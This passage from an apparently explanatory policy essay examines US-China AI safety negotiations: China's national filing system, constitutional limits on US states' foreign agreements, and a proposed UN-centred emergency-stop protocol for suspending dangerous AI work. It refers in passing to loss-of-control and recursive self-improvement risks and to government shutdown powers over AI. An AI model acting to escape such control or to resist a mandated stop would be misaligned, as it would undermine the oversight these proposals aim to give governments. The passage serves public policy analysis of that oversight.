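Outside observers connected the talks with domestic rules. The day before the two presidents met at the White House in September, AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, published a brief on what TC260's new safety framework suggested about the Chinese position. Its September 10 brief, on the CAC's warnings about frontier risks, also covered "three signals" ahead of the talks. This is a sensible way to use domestic documents, since they show which risks Beijing already recognises, but using the filing system as the basis for a joint limit would go much further.

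### California can't sign a treaty

Asia Society expects a process of at least one or two years. That process might produce technical exchanges between testers and some narrow confidence-building steps, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse. Asia Society includes recursive self-improvement and loss of control only in its most optimistic scenario.

Its list of necessary participants includes, on the American side, the Treasury, the State Department, the Commerce Department and its testing centre CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department and several White House offices. On the Chinese side, it includes the CAC, the foreign ministry, the planning agency, the industry and science ministries, the security services and the military. It includes no agency of California, New York or Illinois.

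China's filing system belongs to the national government, so a Chinese negotiator can in principle offer to change it, but the American rules belong to states. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and they need the consent of Congress for an agreement with a foreign power. They can still sign non-binding documents. In 2017, California Governor Jerry Brown met Xi in Beijing and signed one on clean energy with China's science ministry. But courts can strike down a state law that interferes with federal diplomacy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that, like the state AI rules, required disclosure. It made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period, which interfered with the president's agreements on compensation.

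A Californian cap on recursive self-improvement would restrain much of American frontier AI development, because many of the leading American developers are in California. But in a bargain with the United States, Beijing would have no reason to offer anything in return for a limit that was already in place, and Washington couldn't promise to lift the cap if China cheated unless Congress overrode the state.

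One advantage of state laws is that a president can't cancel them. The previous official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. A Chinese official who doubts that American promises last might trust a state statute more than a president's promise.

China's filing system is national, but the officials who negotiate with the United States may not control it, just as Bessent doesn't control Cal OES. The CAC took part in the 2024 talks only as a supporting agency, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Asia Society says the foreign ministry can't direct the CAC or the other bodies that manage AI.

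Asia Society thinks such gaps may be a more immediate obstacle to cooperation than mistrust. The alert channel fits that view, because both presidents wanted it, yet it still lacks basic details. For limits on AI, unwillingness seems to be the larger obstacle for now. Washington showed in June that it could act within days, but in September Trump still didn't want any new guardrails.

### A shared emergency stop

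The proposal that would make the most use of ready-made machinery is for emergencies. It came in November 2025 from a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises every year. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and about 40 experts contributed. According to Concordia AI's summary, they propose a system centred on the United Nations, with shared testing tools and cross-border early warnings. When someone identifies a catastrophic risk, governments would activate international protocols that include suspending risky experiments and halting deployment.

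This would require less of each government than a general pause, because it would be temporary and aimed at a particular danger. It would also have to take effect quickly, since a protocol that takes two years to activate is useless in an emergency. The report is more interesting because of its connection to the CAC, but it isn't government policy. Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Zeng's inclusion in the Chinese delegation, which Asia Society is also watching for, would be one sign of official interest.

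Such a protocol needs an alert, an agreed definition of an emergency, and authority on each side to order the stop. The alert channel exists on paper, but public statements don't cover who would staff it or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. It is also unclear which incidents would count as emergencies, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

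Domestic rules could help with the definition, but they would need revision. The definition that California, New York and Illinois share probably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Concordia AI found that TC260's emergency guidelines mention frontier risks only briefly.

The power to order a stop to dangerous AI work is still mostly a proposal in both countries. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Unlike the filing system, this power would cover experiments inside a company. The nearest American equivalent is the shutdown power that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November. If the legislature adopts it, China would send a warning about a dangerous model to the federal government,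 but the American official with the clearest authority to stop that model might work for California's governor.
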